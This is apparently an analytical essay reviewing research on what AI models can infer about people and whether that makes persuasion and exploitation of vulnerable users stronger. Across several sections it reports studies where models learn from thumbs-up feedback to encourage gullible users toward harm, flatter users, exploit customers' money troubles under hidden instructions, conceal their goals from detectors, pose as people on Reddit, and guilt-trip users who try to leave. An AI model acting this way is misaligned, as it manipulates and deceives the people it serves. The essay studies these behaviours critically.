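The inequality limits what a perfect observer could learn, and real observers can fall far short of that limit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. But they are useless to anyone else until somebody breaks the code.

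Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of prediction methods an observer can use:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve with the data, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the same measure without the data. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) can increase when the data is processed, such as by decoding a message. Adding better methods to V can lower H_V(Y|X), but never below H(Y|X), the uncertainty that a perfect observer would still have. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in physics, adds that the order in which a learner sees the data can change what it learns with a fixed amount of computing.

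A reader who has never heard of a hook turn can't use a remark about one as a clue. A better model has more of this background knowledge and misses fewer clues. This part of Yudkowsky's argument still holds once the limit is taken into account, and it matters a lot when the clues are there.

### Ten weak clues

Suppose 1% of people have a certain illness, and ten clues are each twice as common among people who have it. These might include emails sent at 3 a.m., extra coffee, cancelled plans and short replies. If the clues are independent, the odds that someone who shows all ten has the illness start at 1 to 99, double with each clue, and end at 1,024 to 99, a probability of 91%.

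But all of these clues could result from sleeping badly, so they may overlap, as remarks about hook turns and trams do. If together they are worth only three independent clues, the odds are 8 to 99, a probability of 7.5%. The frames of the falling apple also overlap. As titotal points out, the twenty-first reveals little that the first twenty did not.

A model that did not account for the overlap would give a 91% probability of illness for members of a group in which only 7.5% were ill. A better model would account for the overlap and give 7.5%. That would be an improvement, particularly for anyone the first model had wrongly flagged, but it would not help identify which members of the group were ill.

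Even if the ten clues are independent, few people with the illness show all of them. If each clue appears in 40% of people with the illness and 20% of others, only about one ill person in 10,000 has the full set. A typical ill person shows four, and each of the six missing clues multiplies the odds of illness by 0.6/0.8, which leaves the probability at only 2.8%, up from 1%. A single reminder from a specialist clinic would raise it from 1% to 91% if such reminders were a thousand times as common among people with the illness as among others.

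### Different models, same data

The best score any model gets on a dataset shows that the data contains at least that much information. If every model scores low, that is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the models could all be failing to detect the same information.

When Li and colleagues gave six models the same fictional social media profiles, with pictures, the scores ranged from 16 out of 100 (GPT-4o) to 66 (Gemini) for age, and from 3 to 38 for education. The weaker models evidently missed clues that others found. Adding the pictures lowered the average score for hobbies, which could not happen to a perfect observer because it could ignore them.

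The income scores are harder to interpret. No model reached 6, and the human participants scored zero. But the profiles contained some evidence about income, because the researchers had made each person's income depend on their occupation, and the models scored between 67 and 78 on occupation with pictures. The models may have declined to guess, or the judges may have required a more exact answer than anyone could give.

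Better reasoning helps models identify people. Lermen and colleagues added a reasoning stage to their system and also varied how much reasoning its last model did. For the Hacker News accounts, more reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, but recall at 90% precision barely changed (55.0% and 54.2%). In the harder test with film forums, more reasoning raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. Most people remained unidentified, and 48% of them had mentioned only one film in both places.

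Larger models do not always infer more accurately. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were generally better at inferring attributes than smaller ones in the same family, but that this pattern did not hold consistently between families. In *Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (2025), a small model trained on interviews with older adults in the St. Louis area predicted their personality scores better than the larger models tested, which did not include GPT-4 or Gemini.

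Extra training does not always make personality inference accurate either. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found low agreement with questionnaire scores even for models with extra training, though it used a fairly small set of interviews. To see where the difficulty lies, Di Cursi and colleagues gave models a user's actual trait scores instead of the user's posts, and asked them to fill in the questionnaire accordingly. GPT-4 did this fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its difficulty with real users was mostly in inferring traits from posts. Either the posts revealed little or GPT-4 could not tell what they revealed. Testing a current model on the same posts would help settle which.

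### Different data, same model

More data helps if it contains something new. Lermen and colleagues' system identified people who had discussed ten or more films in both places about 15 times as often as people who had discussed one. But when Di Cursi and colleagues gave models more of each user's Facebook posts, the open models' errors went up and down, and GPT-4's stayed about the same. Each additional film narrows down who someone is, but another hundred posts about football may contain no new evidence of how anxious they are.

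The subject of the extra data also matters. In the Dutch study of births, one survey answer about people's plans was more useful than official records covering the whole population. The interviews by Lundberg and colleagues suggest that such an answer does not always exist. They found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts of school grades, because what mattered differed from family to family.

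### Four causes of error

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, divide the error of a prediction into parts that correspond to different remedies. In simplified form:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from a better ground truth + gain from better data + chance

Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know how large the last term is, because a fact that nobody records today may be easy to record later. They therefore object to calling outcomes "unpredictable" on the basis of current data. Lundberg and colleagues use the term "irreducible error", but they define it relative to a particular set of data, so the disagreement is mostly about words. Yan and Rahal are right that the exact limit is unknown, but the evidence still gives a reasonable idea of which cause matters most for each target.

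| Target | What mainly limits accuracy | What should improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with clues in text or photos | Weak observer | Better models |
| Plans that people have written down | Weak observer | Better models |
| Identity of people who write a lot | Weak observer | Better models |
| Identity of people who write little | Missing data | More text, or a named sample |
| Undiagnosed depression | Missing data | Long recordings of the same person |
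| Lies | Missing data | Records that could contradict the lie |
| Personality | Missing data and unreliable ground truth | More relevant data and better questionnaires |
| Felt emotion | Missing data and unreliable ground truth | Knowledge of the situation, up to a point |
| Life outcomes years ahead | Missing data and real unpredictability | Richer data, up to a point |

These are judgements about the main obstacle, and most targets have more than one. For example, better models should still infer somewhat more from a single voice recording, even if a longer record of the same person would help more.

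Unreliable ground truth causes two problems. If a questionnaire is noisy, a model can get better at inferring the trait while its measured score hardly changes. If the labels are systematically wrong, a better model may reproduce their errors more closely. For example, a model trained on onlookers' emotion labels will get better at predicting what onlookers think. In El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues, onlookers' judgments had almost nothing to do with how excited the speakers said they felt.

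Better models and richer records are most likely to reach their limits in forecasting. Yan and Rahal note that someone's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for three elections ahead, because less can happen in between. If a model had still been reading the messages of Bella's family when her father died, it could have revised its forecast of her grades that week, but only because of the new messages.

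## Vulnerability as a response to influence

A model that reads a man's messages may infer that he is in debt or has recently lost his wife. Such facts may make him vulnerable to some influences but not others. Debt, for example, may make him more likely to take an expensive loan but less likely to book an expensive holiday. A person is vulnerable to a particular influence at a given moment if it works on them, or harms them, more than it would other people.

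A widower three weeks after his wife's funeral may be an easy customer for a medium who offers him a message from her, although he would have laughed at the offer a year earlier. An advertisement for a cruise for two will probably be less effective on him than on his neighbours. A gambler may lose his rent if a bookmaker sends him a free bet on payday. The same offer a week earlier, when his account is empty, can do much less damage unless he borrows.

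A confident expert who seems hard to influence may still be vulnerable to flattery. For example, an experienced engineer may ignore countdown timers and hard-luck stories, yet believe a chatbot that praises her new theory of the stock market. Knowing about flattery does not fully protect her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly logical user who suspects that a chatbot may be telling them what they want to hear. The suspicion made the user much less likely to become convinced of something false, but did not rule it out. The user quickly detected a very sycophantic chatbot, so a mildly sycophantic one may be more dangerous to someone like the engineer. The simulation does not show how often real experts are misled in this way.

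### Two ways of sorting the vulnerable

Philosophers usually classify vulnerability by its source. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) distinguishes between inherent vulnerability, which comes from needs everyone shares, such as food and company, and situational vulnerability, which depends on circumstances. In Edinburgh Law School's *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021), Rogers gives the example of flu, which is more dangerous to somebody already in poor health. She thinks the sources matter because they help establish who owes what to whom.

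The distinction is less useful for predicting whether an influence will succeed. The widower's grief is inherent because anyone can lose someone they love, and situational because he has just lost his wife, but neither label helps to predict whether he will pay the medium. Armstrong (2017) comes closer to explaining this in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, which treats vulnerability as a disposition that depends partly on things outside the person. A key has this kind of disposition, since it can no longer open a door after somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed.

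The EU's AI Act instead uses a list, banning AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people in such situations.

Having a list makes sense because a court can check somebody's age much more easily than their susceptibility to mediums. But the list fits these three people badly. Grief is not on it, so the widower qualifies only if he is old, disabled or poor. The gambler might qualify if his addiction counts as a disability, but payday makes no difference. The expert does not qualify at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also discusses a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques. That ban does not depend on belonging to a listed group and might protect all three.

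### Predicting a purchase and causing one

A person's susceptibility to an influence is the difference between what they would do with it and what they would do without it. For people with characteristics *x*, the average difference is:

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

*Y*(1) is what a person does if the influence reaches them, *Y*(0) is what the same person does if it does not, and E stands for the average. Suppose an online shop has an urgent appeal ("Only two left!") with these effects:

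| | Buy with the appeal | Buy without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night users | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Day users | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

If the shop has shown the appeal to everyone, its records contain only the purchase rates with the appeal, 30% for night users and 10% for day users. A model trained on them would correctly predict that night users buy more, and the shop might conclude that it should target them. But the appeal causes 50 extra purchases per 1,000 night users and 80 per 1,000 day users. If it puts nobody off buying, it causes one in six of the night purchases and four in five of the day purchases.

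The shop's records cannot show whether the appeal influences night users, because the records would be identical if those users bought 30% of the time without it. More records of the same kind or a more intelligent model would not help. To measure the appeal's effect, the shop has to withhold it from some users, preferably at random. If the shop withheld it only from people with empty baskets, the two groups would buy at different rates regardless of the appeal. Even a random test gives only averages for groups, because nobody can both see and not see the same appeal at the same moment.

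The same mistake is easy to make with real people. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. In 2017, texts and emails reminding randomly chosen students to renew their financial aid applications raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half of the students.

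Reminding the half of students least likely to apply, who seem to need it most, would have raised the application rate only from 36.5% to about 38.5%. Reminding a random half would have raised it to about 40%, and choosing the students with the largest estimated effects would have raised it to 41.2%. Students who were very unlikely to apply were probably also unlikely to change their minds because of a text message, and some had dropped out of college.

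Companies that try to keep their customers face a similar problem. According to Athey and colleagues, Eva Ascarza found in 2018 that targeting the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting those whom the offer would affect most. As the title of Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* suggests, an offer could even prompt a customer to leave, for instance by reminding them that their contract is about to end.

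### How a passive observer could fill the gap

Passively collected data may record the results of other people's interventions. The gambler's phone might contain three years of free-bet offers, and his bank statements show what he did after each one and on paydays without one. A model with access to both could estimate how much the offers affect him. The estimate would be imperfect, because bookmakers may send offers when they already expect a customer to bet.

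Theory can also help predict who will respond. The best method Athey and colleagues tried assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. Under this assumption, a reminder that raises one student's chance from 50% to 57% would raise another's only from 5% to 6.5%, so colleges should mainly remind students whose chance of applying is near 50%. Reminding half the students on this basis would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everybody, compared with 68% for the method that estimated effects without the assumption.

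A college can rank students this way with little more than a forecast of who would apply without a reminder, which passive data can provide. But the researchers needed the experiment to learn that the theory was right. In the online shop, the same theory would wrongly imply that the appeal has more effect on night users, who buy 25% of the time without it, than on day users, who buy 2% of the time.

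A language model is trained on text about many scams, advertisements and psychology experiments, so it can make a reasonable guess about what tends to influence recently bereaved people. A particular widower may respond differently from most people in his situation.

A model can also learn from passive data how to run its own experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert who solved puzzles with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The expert first changed each variable to see what happened, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training examples, D never affected E. In later puzzles where D did affect E, the agent experimented, discovered the link and scored close to the maximum.

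The researchers gave a language model a similar task in words, with four worked examples. The model could handle a kind of puzzle that the examples did not cover, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues point out that results in a scientific paper are still experimental results when someone reads them, and the web is full of such reports.

This is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on text can learn only correlations, but a weaker answer to the problem of susceptibility, because the agent still had to experiment on each new puzzle. A model might learn from books how to find out what influences people, but to find out what influences the widower it would have to experiment on him, which is no longer passive observation. A chatbot could easily do this by being encouraging on Monday and blunt on Tuesday, and noting when he follows its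 advice. But people are harder to experiment on than the puzzles, because his reaction on Tuesday may depend on what the chatbot said on Monday.

### Learning from a thumbs-up

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions is running experiments of this kind, even if it doesn't see them as experiments. The chatbot gives varied replies, and training makes it more likely to give replies like the ones users rewarded.

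In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one test, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

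The model could tell the users apart because each conversation came with a description of the user. The descriptions hinted that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the effect also appeared when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, probably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered the bad advice. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the behaviour. The study used simulated users and fairly obvious cues, so it shows that training can produce this kind of targeting but not how often it would happen in practice.

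In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users' wishes are hidden from the model. They trained a small model on simulated users, up to half of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, treating Reddit readers' verdicts as the correct answers.

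The model became more lenient with everybody. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, it was 3 to 4 points more likely to side with posters who were at fault. Asking for honesty made little difference. Across the main training runs, its rate of siding with at-fault posters rose by 11 points when the posters asked it to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

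When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it learned to target its flattery instead of flattering users in general. It sided with at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. The simulated users' opening messages predicted what they wanted with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that read such messages better, or remembered earlier conversations, might learn to target its flattery without being told what users wanted, but the researchers did not test this.

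The best-known real case looks more like general flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI launched the update after good results in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off". It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, but reported no evidence that the model had singled out a susceptible minority.

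Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers also looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. These risks were more common when the user seemed vulnerable. In a separate set of rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average.

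The incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated therefore seems to exist in real feedback. But the link with vulnerability does not show that Claude treats vulnerable people differently. They may ask for different things, such as a verdict on a former partner, and Claude might give anyone else the same answer. A fair test would be to send a model the same request with and without the signs of vulnerability.

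### Models with something to sell

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants. They wrote 540 everyday choices, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher from an airline. For each choice, they recorded which option a model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other one. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. In one pair, one customer wrote that money was extremely tight and the other that it was not an issue.

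Fourteen of the models promoted the option they had tended not to recommend, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. One told a customer to take the voucher because money was tight, although the refund was worth almost three times as much. In the nine openly available models, the instruction raised the rate of such arguments by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for other customers, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

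The models were slightly more likely to exploit a customer's stated knowledge than stated ignorance, so customers who claim expertise may be targets too. Two OpenAI models showed no significant tendency to target customers in distress or financial difficulty. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost never followed the hidden instruction.

The customers in this study stated their troubles, so the models did not have to infer them. The customers were fictional, so the results show which arguments models use but not whether those arguments would persuade real people. A model may appeal to a customer's money worries because salespeople do, even if humor would sell more vouchers.

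### Proving exploitation in court

The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since 2 February 2025. To establish a breach, a regulator must show that an AI system exploits a vulnerability listed in the Act, with the objective or effect of materially distorting somebody's behaviour. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case must be assessed individually and that the European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding.

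Some cases should be fairly clear. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes examples from the guidelines, including scams aimed at older people and predatory loan advertisements aimed at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble.

An ordinary product sold with an urgent appeal is much harder to judge. Distortion is the difference between what people did and what they would otherwise have done, so a regulator with only the online shop's sales records would have the same problem as the shop. It might look for victims among the night buyers, but most of them would have bought anyway. It would also have to show significant harm. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the relevant factors include how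 severe, widespread and reversible it is. One unnecessary pair of shoes would be unlikely to qualify, though the preamble states that harm can build up over time.

The ban covers a system's objective as well as its effect, so a regulator could also use a company's instructions to its chatbot as evidence. But customers and outside auditors usually cannot see those instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise, from the conversation alone, whether a hidden instruction lay behind a sales pitch. It worked well when the instruction only told the model to promote an option. When the instruction also told the model to conceal this goal, the AUC fell to 0.61 for the openly available models and 0.53 for the others, little better than guessing. Including concealed goals in the training data raised the second figure to 0.84, but real companies may conceal their goals in other ways.

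If a chatbot has learned to exploit people from their thumbs-up ratings, there may be no written instruction telling it to do so. A regulator would then have to prove the effect on users, and the best evidence would be an experiment. Online companies often run experiments to improve their sales. If a shop has withheld an urgent appeal from a random half of its users, it already has the figures a regulator needs. Without such a test, it can truthfully say that it does not know whom the appeal affects.

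## Whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger

Suppose a gym's chatbot infers from a man's messages that he has had a mild heart attack. It could tell him, accurately, that regular exercise may lower his risk of another. It could hint that his children will lose their father unless he joins by midnight. It could also threaten to tell his employer about the heart attack.

The first message is rational persuasion, the second is manipulation and the third is coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers people evidence and leaves them free to weigh it, manipulation bypasses or exploits their judgement, and coercion forcibly restricts their options.

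Many people would respond to advice about exercise, or to a false deadline, even if a chatbot knew nothing about them, but the chatbot could not threaten to reveal a person's secret without knowing it.

### From observation to manipulation

The worry that observation leads to manipulation rests on an argument like this:

1. AI models can infer what matters to a person from data the person produces anyway.
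2. A message that fits what matters to someone has more influence on them.
3. Models can do both cheaply for millions of people.
4. Passive observation therefore makes manipulation by AI more dangerous.

Models can infer facts such as someone's job or home town fairly well, but they are much less accurate about personality, where their ratings match people's own only loosely. Even an accurate inference may not be enough to make persuasion stronger, because a model may infer that a man is a worried father without being able to predict whether worry makes him more likely to join a gym.

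Most of the research is about the second claim, and its early results conflicted. In 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to fit people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these messages had significantly more influence than untailored ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. But *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) lists Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 study of political messages among those that found no benefit from tailoring.

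### Debates and conversations

The best-known evidence that knowing a person makes persuasion stronger comes from online debates. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic facts about the other, such as gender, age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the people debating it had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards the opposing view than people who debated a human. If the chance of moving were 50% after debating a human, it would be about 64% after debating GPT-4 with these facts.

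GPT-4 without the facts did not significantly outperform human debaters. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of such research, takes this as a sign that personalisation was crucial. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-4 with the facts can beat humans by a significant margin and GPT-4 without them by a slightly smaller, non-significant one. To measure what the facts add, researchers have to compare the two versions with each other.

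*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) made that kind of comparison on a much larger scale, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. For some participants, the model received their initial rating and their reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers trained the model on this kind of information plus nine facts such as age and party affiliation.

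Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered far more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
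| Picking each reply with software trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |

A model simply told to be persuasive shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and personalisation increased that effect by about a twentieth. Instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This loss of accuracy is a more immediate reason to worry about manipulation than the small gain from personal data.

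Models can be very persuasive with strangers. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models moved people's views by 4.6 points more than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

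When the researchers limited a model's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the conditions, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. In text conversations, making many factual claims may therefore matter more than knowing the listener.

Tailoring an argument to a person can also make it less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, these analogies made it about 7 points less effective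 at reducing confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. A warm tone without the analogies also made it less effective, but a warm chatbot that used them was about as effective as a neutral one that didn't.

The tailoring in this experiment was unusually obvious. The chatbot introduced its analogies by mentioning the person's background, so people may have recognised this as a sales technique. The analogies also made the answers longer without adding any reasons. A model that chose different arguments for a nurse and an accountant, without mentioning their jobs, might be more persuasive.

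### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth added a group that received untailored answers, and the difference was not significant. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports a study in which conversations with a personalised GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by about 21%. But every persuasive conversation in that study responded to the person's own theory, so researchers have no untailored version to compare with and cannot tell how much the personalisation contributed.

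A conversation also narrows the gap between models that have personal data and models that don't. Someone who opposes a tax will usually say why, and even a model that started with no information about them can respond to the reason. A profile then adds only what the person has not mentioned. The writer of a single advertisement can't hear the reader's reasons, so personal data should help more there.

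However, the evidence for that is weak. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms, some tailored to women, men, younger adults or older adults. The tailored versions did not significantly increase likes, comments or other engagement, and some reduced it. Meta's software chose which people within each audience saw an advertisement, so this was not a clean experiment. Age and sex are also crude guides to what someone wants.

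Better data might make personalized persuasion more effective. As Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* explains, studies differ in whether they tailor messages to demographics, personality or moral values. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to someone's age or job should not work if the person does not care much about it. They recommend using personality or moral values instead. This fits Matz and colleagues' positive results, but it is a problem for the argument about passive observation, because personality is one of the things models infer worst.

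Most trials give the model correct information about the person, usually from a questionnaire, but a model that has to infer this information will sometimes be wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, messages written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse at raising donations than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of the paper's two studies.

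Suppose a correct guess about someone raises their expected donation by *g*, a wrong one lowers it by *l*, and the model guesses correctly with probability *p*. The average gain from tailoring the appeal is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If *l* equals *g*, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a fifth of the gain of one that is always right. A model could do better by tailoring only when it is confident.

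*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. Providing information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign a petition. Personalisation could therefore matter more for purchases or donations than the political trials suggest.

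*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalisation, so pooling the trials does not yet settle whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger.

### Tailoring to what people never told the model

An experiment on Reddit came much closer to passive observation. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI accounts reply to these posts. For some posts, a language model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models then used these guesses to write a reply tailored to that person.

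The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 478 posts. Tailored AI replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic AI replies 16.8%, replies from a model trained on the forum's past successes 9.0%, and ordinary users' replies 2.7%. Comparing the AI with ordinary users overstates its advantage, because some of those users made little effort, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. But the tailored and generic replies also did better than at least 96% of the forum's most successful users.

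The difference between 18.0% and 16.8% is far too small to show that the inferred attributes helped, but it does not rule out that they did. If the researchers divided the posts evenly between the three kinds of AI reply, the true effect of tailoring could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points worse to 10 better. The summary also does not report how often the inferences were correct, so readers cannot tell whether they were wrong or were correct but did not help.

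The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, but its subjects had not consented and did not know they were arguing with AI. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them. Some comments invoked professional expertise or personal trauma. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning. The researchers' preprint is no longer online and the paper remains unpublished, so its results have less standing than those of the other trials.

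*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils after each turn, along with an instruction to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

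The measurements may not have caused these large differences. The ordinary chatbot lacked the instruction as well as the data, and the adapting one asked fewer questions, which could have made it sound more confident. In an earlier test, judges saw signs of adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and the instruction, and in 15% when it had only the instruction. So the data affected what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that the model learned anything true about the person. A useful control would be to give the model a stranger's pulse. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from the model's change of style rather than from information about the person's body.

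### Cheap messages and scarce attention

The third claim, that models can do this cheaply for millions of people, is true of writing tailored messages as well as guessing what each person is like, since a tailored paragraph costs almost nothing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models also change political views more than standard campaign advertisements do. But trials pay people to read and reply, while a campaign has to get their attention without paying them.

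Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference knowing a person makes to persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end of the study, another group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their view.

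Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about supporting a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. A one-point shift would be enough to decide a close election, but the estimate for secret persuasion was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The secret chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage one. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it in a conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Even among people who encountered its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

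Velez and colleagues did not compare chatbots that knew more or less about their users, so their study does not measure how much personal data helps persuasion. But their chatbot had advantages that most experimental ones lack, because users had become familiar with it and those who already used another AI model could import a summary of their preferences. Even so, users rated the version that secretly tried to persuade them as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but more users might then notice.

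Secrecy also made a shopping chatbot less effective in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). When the chatbot actively promoted sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 40.7% when it had instructions to hide its persuasive intent and 22.4% among people who saw sponsored products in ordinary search results. Secret persuasion worked much better here than it did for basic income, perhaps because someone who is shopping has already raised the subject.

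### Goodbyes, secrets and the right moment

Trials of political persuasion usually measure one conversation between strangers about an opinion. But people return to companion apps for company, and may talk to the same character for months. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT play the user, chat briefly with a companion and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps.

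Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed for an answer with more questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The users were simulated, so these conversations show what the apps do but not how real people respond. The companions needed no psychological profile, only a sign that the user was about to leave, which suggests that observation can help with the timing of persuasion even when it does little to improve the wording.

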